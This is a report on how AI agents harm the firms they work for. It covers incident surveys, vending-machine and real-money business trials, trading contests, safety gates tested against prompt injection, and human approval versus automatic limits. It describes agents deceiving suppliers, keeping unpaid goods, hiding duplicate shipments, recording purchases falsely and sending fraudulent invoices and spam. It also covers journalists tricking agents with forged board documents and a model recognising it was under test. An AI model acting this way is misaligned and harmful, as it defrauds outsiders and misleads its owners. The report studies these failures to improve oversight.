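The Harris Poll surveyed 685 chief information officers (CIOs) in eight countries for Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI agents. According to The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026), 53% of the British CIOs had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers, compared with 31% across all eight countries. This definition is closer to a self-inflicted incident than CSA's because it requires both a breach and a consequence. But it could still include cases in which customers bore the harm or an attacker caused the breach.

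The poll may have had few British respondents. In an earlier round, described in Dataiku's *The 7 Career-Making AI Decisions for CIOs in 2026*, only 75 of the 600 respondents were in the UK, and all worked for companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million or the regional equivalent. Even a random sample of 75 would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. That is not enough to explain the gap between the UK and the other countries, but a poll of large companies does not justify a headline about "UK firms" in general.

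Only 49% of the British CIOs could produce an audit trail of what an agent had done. Firms without an audit trail will miss some breaches, so firms that monitor their agents well may report more incidents than firms that do not.

Several other surveys appeared in 2026. *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* (Kelly, 2026) reports figures from the software company ServiceNow. *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (DIGIT, 2026) covers research by Gravitee, and *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a survey by the analyst firm EMA. The data-security company Rubrik supported the research in *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (Economist Enterprise, 2026). CSA also published a second survey.

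| Survey | What counted | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, with Token Security | A security incident involving an AI agent or autonomous workflow | 65% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, second survey | A security incident involving an AI agent | 47% |
| Dataiku, in The News International | A policy breach that affected the business or customers | 31% (UK 53%) |
| ServiceNow, in Kelly | An "agentic security incident" | 88% (UK only) |
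| Gravitee, in DIGIT | An AI agent security incident | About 50% |
| EMA, in Mascellino | An agent acting beyond its intended scope | 65% |
| Economist Enterprise, with Rubrik | A "disruptive agent-related incident" | 98% |

The shares range from 31% to 98%, and the two British figures differ by 35 points although they appeared within a month of each other. Differences in wording and respondents probably explain much of this. According to Claw Times, more than half of the enterprises with agents in CSA's second survey had seen them act outside their intended boundaries, but 47% reported an incident, so some respondents evidently did not count every such action as an incident.

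The closest to an independent survey comes from BSI, the British standards body, which sells certification and training rather than agent software. *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) reports BSI's finding that three in four businesses had an AI failure in the past year, and that fewer than half had a formal process for managing incidents. BSI asked about all kinds of AI, so its figure can't be used to check the vendors' figures for agents.

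### Why none of these gives a rate

The rate at which agents harm their principals is the number of harmful actions divided by the total number of actions taken. The collections and surveys don't count total actions, so they can't be used to calculate this rate. If agents caused 10 reported incidents in 1 million actions one year and 40 in 10 million the next, the number of incidents would quadruple, but the rate would fall from 10 per million to 4. The sharp rise in Cyera's incident count is therefore compatible with agents becoming less reliable, more reliable or neither.

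The surveys have a related problem, because a firm that uses agents more is more likely to have at least one incident. If each action independently has a probability p of causing an incident, the chance of at least one in n actions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 100,000, a firm whose agents take 10,000 actions a year has about a 10% chance. At 100,000 actions the chance is 63%, and at 1 million it is almost 100%. Nearly any of the survey results could therefore come from equally reliable agents, depending on how much the firms used them.

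Selective reporting distorts the collections further. Wang and colleagues note that the public record may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in English, while failures that firms catch internally rarely appear. Selective reporting also skews comparisons between types of harm, since a wiped database is harder to hide than an overpaid invoice.

The sources also overlap, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. Wang and colleagues and Cyera both used the AI Incident Database, and both include PocketOS and Kiro. Cyera also used OECD trackers, which can contain publicity from other vendors. OECD's entry *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026) describes a forecast from Rubrik, the company that supported the 98% survey. OECD classed it as a hazard because nobody had been harmed, but anyone who counted tracker entries without reading them would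 include it.

Calculating a usable rate would require a group of firms chosen before anyone knew which had had incidents. Each firm would record how many payments, deletions and other consequential actions its agents took, how many of these went beyond what it had authorised, and how much the firm lost after any recovery. Firms would also have to record errors that did no harm. Wang and colleagues also want repositories to record the agent's level of autonomy, the number of steps it took between a person's last input and the harm, any checkpoint in between, whether the damage was reversible and who suffered it.

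Cloud and payment companies could supply some of this information from their own systems. A provider such as Railway could count the deletions that agents request and how many of them customers then try to reverse, which would give an approximate error rate for one kind of action on one platform. Some customers would never notice that anything was missing, so the provider would also need to ask customers about a random sample of the deletions they hadn't questioned.

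## Controlled tests of agents with money and tools

Researchers running a controlled test know what the agent was supposed to do and how many attempts it made, which they cannot learn from the incident collections and surveys. They can also repeat a task with a different model or a new safeguard. Researchers have tested AI agents this way with small shops, trading accounts and simulated office software.

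### Project Vend

In spring 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses. According to Anthropic, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder, and dealt with customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and, without telling the agent, acted as its wholesaler.

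The shop lost money, mostly because Claudius charged too little. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke and others made similar requests, so Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. This caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Claudius also gave discount codes to people who argued for them, and gave away goods ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up nearly all its customers. With that discount, a shop has to mark up a product by a third over cost to break even. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius announced that it would end the discount codes, but offered them again within days.

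Other errors came from invented facts. For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also said it had discussed restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and later said it would deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic doesn't know what set off that episode.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius ran on the newer Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It got a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It could also collect payment before ordering. Anthropic still did not let it pay suppliers itself, so a person checked every purchase. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

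One of the most effective changes, according to Anthropic, was requiring Claudius to check both the price and the delivery date with its research tools before quoting either. Prices rose and promised waits got longer, but both became more realistic.

A second agent, "Seymour Cash", acted as chief executive and was supposed to impose discipline. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the whole price of an item, while a discount cost only part. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Both agents ran on the same model, so Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's weaknesses.

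Anthropic made many changes at once and kept adjusting the setup, so it is hard to tell how much each one helped. According to Anthropic, employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have improved its results even with the old model.

### Customers who try to break the shop

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. They had more than 500 users and $14,000 in sales, but none of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in.

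In the most expensive exchange, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 offered customers $50 of store credit for $1. One customer asked for a thousand of these, and the agent agreed to sell him $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Andon Labs calls this a direct loss of $49,000, but the shop had not yet lost any cash. It owed the customer goods, and the actual loss would have depended on what he ordered and whether anyone honoured the credit.

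The same agent also sold special orders for $1 each, including a Tesla Cybertruck. When someone asked whether this was viable, it estimated that the goods would cost $493,345 against $40 of revenue and asked Andon Labs for guidance. It then cancelled orders from the promotion. The agent could have made this estimate before the first sale, but did so only when questioned. Andon Labs likewise found that reminding agents of their profit goal helped to counter customers' demands.

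In November 2025 Anthropic let outsiders test Claudius, an AI agent that ran a vending machine. A Wall Street Journal column by Joanna Stern, republished by To Vima, describes three weeks with the machine in the newspaper's office. Claudius began with $1,000. It first needed human approval for its orders but could later spend up to $80 on its own, according to Futurism.

Nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. One spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine, and Claudius declared a day of free goods. Another cited a fake company rule and told it to stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. Claudius also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, and gave them all away. It was soon more than $1,000 in the red, though the newspaper returned the PlayStation. A PlayStation costs several times $80, so an $80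 limit could have stopped the purchase only if the person approving larger orders had refused it.

After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added the chief-executive agent. This worked until a journalist produced a forged company document and minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended the chief executive's powers. Both agents accepted the documents, and everything was free again. The better model and second agent did not prevent this because neither agent could check who was on the board. A minimum price enforced by the checkout software would have prevented it, whatever the agents believed.

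Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent might have lost track of its goals because its *context window*, the text a model can take into account at once, had filled up. An earlier simulation gives some reason to doubt this: in *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2025) found no clear link between when an agent broke down and when its context window filled up. However, he tested older models, and no journalists presented his agents with forged minutes.

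Most of the newsroom losses don't meet the definition of a self-inflicted incident, because people deliberately deceived the agent. The invented payment account and the cubes sold below cost fit the definition better. The journalists' tricks still show which controls depended on the agent's judgement.

By June 2026, Andon Labs had agents running a shop in San Francisco and a café in Sweden. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports a trial in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked an agent called Vendo to obtain supplies for a conference. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But without anyone deceiving it, Vendo lost track of several orders when requests came in together and recorded items as bought when they were not. It ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived just in time.

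### A simulated year of vending

Project Vend was a single shop that kept changing. Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs developed earlier, lets many models run the same simulated business. In the original version, Petersson found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs that collapsed because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in an irrelevant loop.

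Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. It pays $2 a day for the site, and the run ends early if the agent cannot pay for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go bankrupt, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs.

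In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the Vending-Bench leaderboard with $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) put GPT-6 Sol second with $14,428, while Grok 4.7 made $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235. The older Claude Opus 5 had made $11,182. The difference between the two Opus models might be chance, since the leaderboard lists a margin of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5's average.

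Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn roughly $63,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Even the best models fall well short of that, and GPT-6 Astra earned about a quarter of it. In June, Petersson had told Fortune that he did not think humans could do much better than the AI running Anthropic's vending machine. His statement is hard to reconcile with the estimate, although he was talking about a real machine and the estimate is for a simulated one. Petersson also runs a company that builds such businesses.

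An agent can reach a high balance while exceeding its authority. Andon Labs found that all three models in its September test deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. In the simulation, such deception can only raise the score. A real owner could be sued or lose the supplier, and might well have refused permission if the agent had asked.

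### Real businesses with a bank card

In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* let three models each invent five businesses and run them with real money and no human help. Each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, email and web hosting. The agents could not send unsolicited messages to potential customers and had to offer easy refunds (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

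| Model | Sales, all five businesses | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

All 15 businesses lost money, a total of about $2,740 from the original $15,000. The 12 sales brought in $698, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) ("AI opens 15 real companies"). GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first without selling anything. It had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, although Andon Labs attributed that conclusion more to pessimism than to data.

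These losses are mostly ordinary business risk. Andon Labs knowingly put up the capital, and a new company that spends money on advertising will often show a loss after three days. Counting any of the $2,740 as self-inflicted harm would require finding a payment that Andon Labs would have refused at the time.

Bottleneck Labs ran a test with fewer rules about what the agents could do. In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent had 24 hours to expand an existing phone app, with $350 and administrator access to a computer. It earned nothing and gained five users. The headline loss was $447, but the cash balance fell by only $99.50, so the rest was presumably the cost of running the model.

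Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) repeated the test with seven models for 72 hours, giving each one $300 and telling it to make as much money as possible. Again, none earned any revenue. The total loss was nearly $3,200, of which about $2,800 was model costs and only $360 was spending in the outside world. A cap on the bank card would not have limited most of this loss. The $50,000 cloud bill described earlier also built up through paid calls rather than purchases.

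The agents also did things that an honest business owner would probably have forbidden. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then used the payment company Stripe to invoice strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices at once. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Such conduct would have harmed outsiders first, but a real firm could also have lost its payment account and faced accusations of fraud.

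### Trading contests

Trading contests usually rank models by profit, which doesn't separate poor judgement from malfunction. The best known is Alpha Arena, run by the company Nof1 in October and November 2025. Six language models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency derivatives without human approval of their orders. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%. The other four lost between roughly 30% and 63%.

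Those losses could have happened without any malfunction, because the contracts allowed *leverage*, which let a trader take a position larger than its stake. At ten times leverage, a 5% fall in price wipes out half the stake, even if the software carries out the order perfectly. Each model also had only one run, over the same few weeks, so luck may explain much of the ranking. Nof1's follow-up contest moved to US shares and ran each model under four sets of instructions. That allows more comparisons, but still covers only a short period in one market.

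To find operational errors, an investigator has to compare each order with what the agent was trying to do and with the data it had. Suppose an agent decides to buy 1,000 shares because it expects the price to rise. If it buys them and the price falls, its forecast was wrong, but it made no operational error. If it orders 10,000 shares, or sells instead of buying, it has made an operational error. Either error could still make money, so a ranking by profit could hide it.

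Nof1 reported a clear case of models misreading data rather than forecasting poorly. Its early prompts listed prices with the newest first, and several models read them as if the oldest came first, although the prompt stated the order. A list of 100, 102 and 105, for example, would mean that the price had fallen to 100, but a model reading it backwards would see a rise to 105 and might buy for that reason. Nof1 fixed the problem by reversing the lists.

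### A safety gate that missed owner-harm

Other tests examine software meant to block an agent's harmful actions. Zhang and Jiang, whose definition of owner-harm appeared earlier, tested a safety gate called Nous, which checks an agent's actions before they take effect. Nous first applies 46 fixed rules. A filter then lets obviously harmless actions through. For each remaining action, a language model gives three answers, and the majority decides. A final set of rules inspects files and sequences of actions.

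Zhang and Jiang used two existing tests. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will help with wrongdoing such as cybercrime and fraud, and they used 176 harmful and 176 harmless requests from it. AgentDojo gives an agent ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and Slack software, but plants an attacker's instructions in what the agent reads. It has 27 of these injection tasks, such as one that tells a banking agent to send money to the attacker.

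| System | Harmful AgentHarm requests caught | AgentDojo injection tasks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nous, all layers tested | 100% | 4 of 27 (14.8%) |
| General language model | 62.7% | 16 of 27 (59.3%) |

Nous raised no false alarms on AgentHarm and allowed 95 of 97 legitimate tasks on AgentDojo. Its fixed rules alone caught one of the 27 injections. With so few tasks, the full system's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 33%.

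Zhang and Jiang blame the vocabulary of the rules, which they had derived from AgentHarm, where harmful actions use tools that run scripts or read files. AgentDojo's agents use tools with names such as "send_money" and "update_calendar", which the rules did not include, so a rule written to detect a dangerous script could not match a bank transfer. The general language model had no such rules, and its two scores differed by only 3.4 percentage points. Zhang and Jiang conclude that owner-harm is not inherently harder to recognise.

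The comparison is weaker than it looks in the table. On AgentHarm, the general model was given the user's request and the agent's planned action, but on AgentDojo it was given the attacker's planted instruction instead of the action. An order to steal money is easier to recognise than a payment that looks normal, so the small gap may partly reflect an easier task. The general model also raised false alarms on about 16% of AgentHarm's harmless requests. At that rate, a firm whose agents take 1,000 harmless actions a day would get about 160 needless interruptions.

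Better payment rules would not solve the whole problem, because many harmful payments look correct in isolation. In the earlier example, the agent pays a genuine supplier €18,400, which is a plausible amount. Only a comparison with the invoice for €1,840 reveals the error. Zhang and Jiang make the same argument about attacks, and estimate that a gate that compares the user's goal with the action could catch 40–60% of the AgentDojo tasks.

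The researchers first tried adding the user's goal to the gate's input as plain text, but detection fell from 14.8% to 8.3%. The pilot covered only 12 AgentDojo tasks, so 8.3% is a single task, and the fall could easily be chance. The researchers suspect that the gate needs an explicit step that compares the action with the goal.

AgentDojo also involves an attacker in every injection task, so its scores do not measure how well a gate catches an agent's own mistakes. Zhang and Jiang built another test, with 300 harmful scenarios, that comes closer to measuring this. The complete gate caught 85.3% of the scenarios overall, but only 64.3% of those about destroying the owner's data and 70% of those about acting without required approval. The final layer greatly improved detection of hijacked agents but did not improve detection in either of these categories. These figures probably overstate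 the gate's performance, because Zhang and Jiang wrote the scenarios after tuning it, and one person labelled them all.

Nous also ran alongside an existing rule-based system for more than 11 days of real use. The two gave the same result on 99.47% of 30,204 calls. Nous flagged 157 calls that the other system had passed, and a manual review of a sample found real problems. But the reviewer was the system's developer, who knew Nous's results. The high agreement rate is also weak evidence when nearly all calls are harmless, since a gate that approved everything would have a high rate too.

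### Accidental damage without an attacker

A test of accidental damage needs an ordinary request, a harmful action the agent could take, and no one trying to cause harm. In ToolEmu, an early example published by Ruan and colleagues in 2024, a second language model simulates the tools, so the agent can appear to delete files or transfer money without doing so. The user's request leaves out something important, which the agent has to notice or ask about.

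The main set has 144 cases across 36 toolkits. An automatic evaluator judged that even the safest agent tested failed in 23.9% of them. Human reviewers considered 68.8% of the failures it flagged to be valid real-world failures. The agents are now several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The method is still useful because a tester can repeat the same vague request and count how often an agent guesses instead of asking.

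In OpenAI's testing of GPT-5.6, the agent deleted the wrong three virtual machines, a case that would suit such a test well. A tester could run this scenario hundreds of times, varying only whether the machines the user named exist. The agent would pass if it stopped to ask and fail if it deleted any other machine, so the result would not depend on anyone's opinion of the agent's motives.

Rare failures take many test runs to rule out. After 300 independent runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 runs without a failure. Testers therefore tend to choose scenarios in which failure is likely. This makes models easier to compare, but the resulting percentage is not the failure rate in daily use.

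### When the test differs from the job

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* ("AI runs a vending machine for a year", 2026) relays a report by Andon Labs on Claude Fable 5.2, which came 12th on Vending-Bench 2. The model recalled details of the benchmark from its published paper, including how it calculates demand. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customer complaints were part of the test. It also bargained weakly and placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices.

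Here the suspicion coincided with a worse score but may not have caused it. In a safety test, suspicion could instead improve the score, because a model that treats every odd request as a trap may refuse a deletion that it would carry out in real work. Using real money does not fully remove the problem, because an agent with a new bank account and orders to get rich within three days is also in an unusual situation.

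Safety tests also tend to neglect the user's role. Wang and colleagues point out that benchmarks measure whether the model behaved safely without varying what the user knew, when the user could have stopped the agent, or whether anyone could undo the result. Two companies could use models with the same score and suffer very different losses if only one keeps backups that the agent cannot reach.

Permissions are also usually simpler in a test than in real use. A simulated tool behaves only as its designer expects, so it would reproduce the PocketOS deletion only if the designer had included both the forgotten token and the missing delay. A firm could make the test more realistic by copying its own system, substituting harmless data and harmless credentials with the same permissions, and giving the agent a week of routine work.

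## What human approval and automatic limits can stop

A firm can stop an agent's mistake before it takes effect by asking a person to approve the action or by having software block it. The main argument for human approval is that nobody can write a rule for every mistake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) attributes this to the flexibility that makes agents useful. Because an agent works out its own steps, its developers cannot list every sequence of actions or every failure in advance, and testing long tasks thoroughly costs more than most deployers can afford. Somebody therefore has to judge the agent's actions while it works, since a review afterward comes too late if the agent has done something irreversible.

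A person also knows many things that nobody would think to put in a rule. Few vending machine owners would write a rule against selling a Tesla for $1, or against giving everything in a wallet to a stranger who told a story about a lobster. But almost anyone asked to approve either action would refuse if they could see the amounts.

People reject agents' proposals when they have something worth reading. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that the company's coding agent presents for approval, but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and a user who skips it may waste an hour. Some of the rejected plans were probably turned down over taste rather than danger, but the rejections suggest that users read the plans.

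### How people use approval prompts

Users who accept 97% of commands are not necessarily careless, because a perfect reviewer would also accept 97 of every 100 commands if those 97 were harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* earlier reported a rate of 93%. The rise could reflect safer commands or less attention, and to find out which, someone has to plant a dangerous request and count how many people refuse it.

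Anthropic tested human approval with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, in which a second language model reviews the agent's commands, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers blocked only six commands that the check had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

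The testers had less reason to be careful than an agent's owner would, because they were not working on their own projects and a wrong approval could not destroy their data. Anthropic also published the result while announcing that the automatic check would become the default, and its product is more useful with fewer interruptions. The 13.6% figure may therefore be too low for someone guarding a real database. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, since the testers' stakes did not change. However, it may only reflect that the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest.

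*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found much better detection in an easier setting. In one part of the study, 34 people who did not work in software approved or refused each of 18 actions that an assistant proposed during a simulated day of email and travel. Participants blocked 59.6% of the seven actions that went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet, but 12 of the 34 still approved the deletion. The prompts were short and in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were wrong, so participants had good reason to keep looking. A developer may see hundreds of sound requests between two bad ones.

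Another 35 participants first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. For each they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" 81% of the time. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% among people who had set no rules. Setting rules may have made them feel already protected, but Yan did not test that explanation. Yan also recruited some of the 35 later, without random assignment, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people in the two groups.

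*Automation bias* is people's tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. Refusing an approval prompt also takes extra effort, because the person has to work out what is wrong with the command and tell the agent what to do instead, while accepting takes one click.

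Many prompts also leave out what a reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists user review as a contributing factor in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had let the agent approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. Citigroup's trader had the same difficulty because the box containing 711 alerts showed only 18 lines.

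Better displays may not make human review more accurate. In the user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors when they read a standard list of an agent's steps. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and feel more confident, but it did not make them meaningfully more accurate. The added confidence could make an owner less careful.

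Developers who review an agent's code carefully are not much more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest. Knowing about the risks did not help either, as 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not.

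Volunteers described their own habits, so the exact shares may not apply to developers in general. More worryingly, developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more without close review, so they may be least attentive where they have delegated most. But developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of old and new code were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to live systems without close review.

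Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of those rules covered every command run through Python or a similar language, which permits almost anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, so these figures are not good evidence of growing trust. A tool designed to treat repeated approval as a preference for fewer prompts could remove a check that the user would want when less tired or rushed.

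### Machine speed and selective approval

Even an attentive reviewer may be too slow. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) argues that agents propose actions at "machine time" while manual approval works at "human time". Yan's participants spent about 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or roughly eight seconds each. At that pace, one person would need 33 hours to approve the ledger agent's 15,000 calls, which took under an hour to run. Approving Knight's 4 million trades would take about a year of nonstop work.

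A firm can hire more reviewers or tell them to work faster, but rushed reviewers tend to stop reading. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when requests arrive faster than people can judge them and reviewers start approving by reflex. This can go unnoticed for a long time, until something fails, because approvals look the same in the records whether or not anyone read the requests. Fatmi's company develops an automatic alternative, so he has an interest in the argument, but the arithmetic does not depend on his product.

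Defenders of approval reply that most actions don't need it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate with three steps. One set of rules blocks dangerous actions, a second lets low-risk actions through, and a person decides the rest. The designer sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. An agent that edits a thousand draft files and makes one bank transfer would then need approval only for the transfer.

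Selective approval works well for the bank transfer but poorly for the ledger agent, whose calls cost about $3.30 each. Nobody would have considered a single call large. The commissions in PwC's case also passed one at a time, and the loss appeared only when someone added them up. Selective approval therefore also needs a running total of the amounts.

Classifying actions is also difficult. Yan built a tool that used a language model to classify an agent's actions by their likely consequences, then simulated a user who had forbidden one category. The tool failed to stop 14% of the software functions in that category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the share it missed to 11% but raised the share it wrongly stopped to 7%.

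An action's name may not show whether the action is reversible, as the difference between Railway's two interfaces showed. Vendors could state this in the permission prompt, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends. Crane might never have seen such a prompt, since his agent did not ask for permission, but vendors that had to state whether an action is reversible would at least have to check.

### When asking is worth the cost

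Whether to ask depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the action is wrong
- *d*, the chance that the reviewer notices if it is
- *L*, the loss that the principal could not recover
- *c*, the cost of asking, including the reviewer's time and the delay

A review prevents an expected loss of p × d × L, so the principal should ask when

p × d × L > c

Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and could cause a $100,000 loss, and having a person review it costs $5. If the reviewer catches half of the bad actions, the review is worth 0.001 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $50, ten times its cost. If the reviewer catches only 5%, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, reviewing the same action is worth $5 and only breaks even.

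Each approval request can also make the reviewer worse at judging the next one. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day, each with a 0.1% chance of being wrong. An error would lose $100,000 on any of ten actions and $100 on any of the other 90. Each review costs $5. If the owner reviews all 100 actions and catches 5% of errors, the reviews prevent an expected loss of about $50 a day and cost $500. If the owner reviews only the ten large ones and catches 17%, the reviews prevent $170 and cost $50. The detection rates come from Anthropic's test and would differ elsewhere. But if reviewers pay less attention as prompts increase, an owner can prevent more loss by reviewing fewer actions.

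Asking for approval also costs money when the reviewer refuses a good action. Yan's participants blocked about 6% of the actions their task required. If each wrong refusal costs $100 in delay, that adds nearly $6 to each request on average, more than the $5 for the review itself.

Of the four quantities, p is the hardest to know, because neither the incident collections nor the surveys give a rate. An owner can instead calculate how high p would have to be to justify a review. If the loss is $100,000 and a review costs $5, a reviewer who catches 5% of wrong actions is worth paying for only if more than one action in 1,000 is wrong. For a reviewer who catches half, the threshold is one in 10,000. Many owners could say whether their agent's error rate on a given kind of task is above the threshold, even if they could not estimate p itself.

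The same rule applies to a check by software, which costs far less. Fatmi's prototype typically took about 2 milliseconds, and rarely more than 10, to compare an action with written policies. Anthropic's automatic check is slower because it uses a language model, but it doesn't interrupt anyone. If it caught 89% of bad actions, it would prevent $89 of expected loss in the example.

Anthropic's check did less well in a test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, missing 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. A request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), for example, does not give permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The check also wrongly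 blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would trigger about four false alarms daily.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The decision rule supports dividing the work this way, as long as the person gets few enough requests to read each one.

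### How automatic limits work

A hard limit works even if the agent, the reviewer and any checking model are all wrong about the action, because it depends only on an amount, a count or a permission.

A *size cap* blocks any single action above a set amount, and a *rate cap* limits how many actions an agent can take in a given time. With a $500 cap on each transfer, Lobstar Wilde could not have sent tokens worth more than $250,000 at once. Both caps together can still allow a large total, since ten $500 transfers a minute add up to $300,000 in an hour.

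The total also grows with the number of agents. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) simulates a group of purchasing agents that share a $250,000 limit on irreversible losses. Before each purchase, the system sets aside 52% of the price, its estimate of what the owner could not recover. A $50,000 purchase uses $26,000 of the limit, so the system allows nine and refuses the tenth, whichever agent requests it. The comparison system caps each purchase at $50,000 and limits each agent's rate, but has no shared total, so it would allow ten different agents to make one such purchase each. But routine demand already fills about 85% of the shared limit, which leaves little room for legitimate purchases on a busy day.

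A *budget checked before each action* can limit one agent's running costs in the same way. The software estimates what the next call will cost, sets that amount aside, and blocks the call if the remaining budget can't cover it. Khan tested such a budget in 1,000 simulated sessions, and none overspent when the system reported charges correctly. When it under-reported them, all 1,000 overspent, by 138% on average. Comparing the budget with the actual bill after every three calls reduced the number of sessions that overspent to 593, with an average overspend of about 23%. InfoQ notes that a cost can take a day to appear in cloud providers' billing data, so the software has to count the calls itself.

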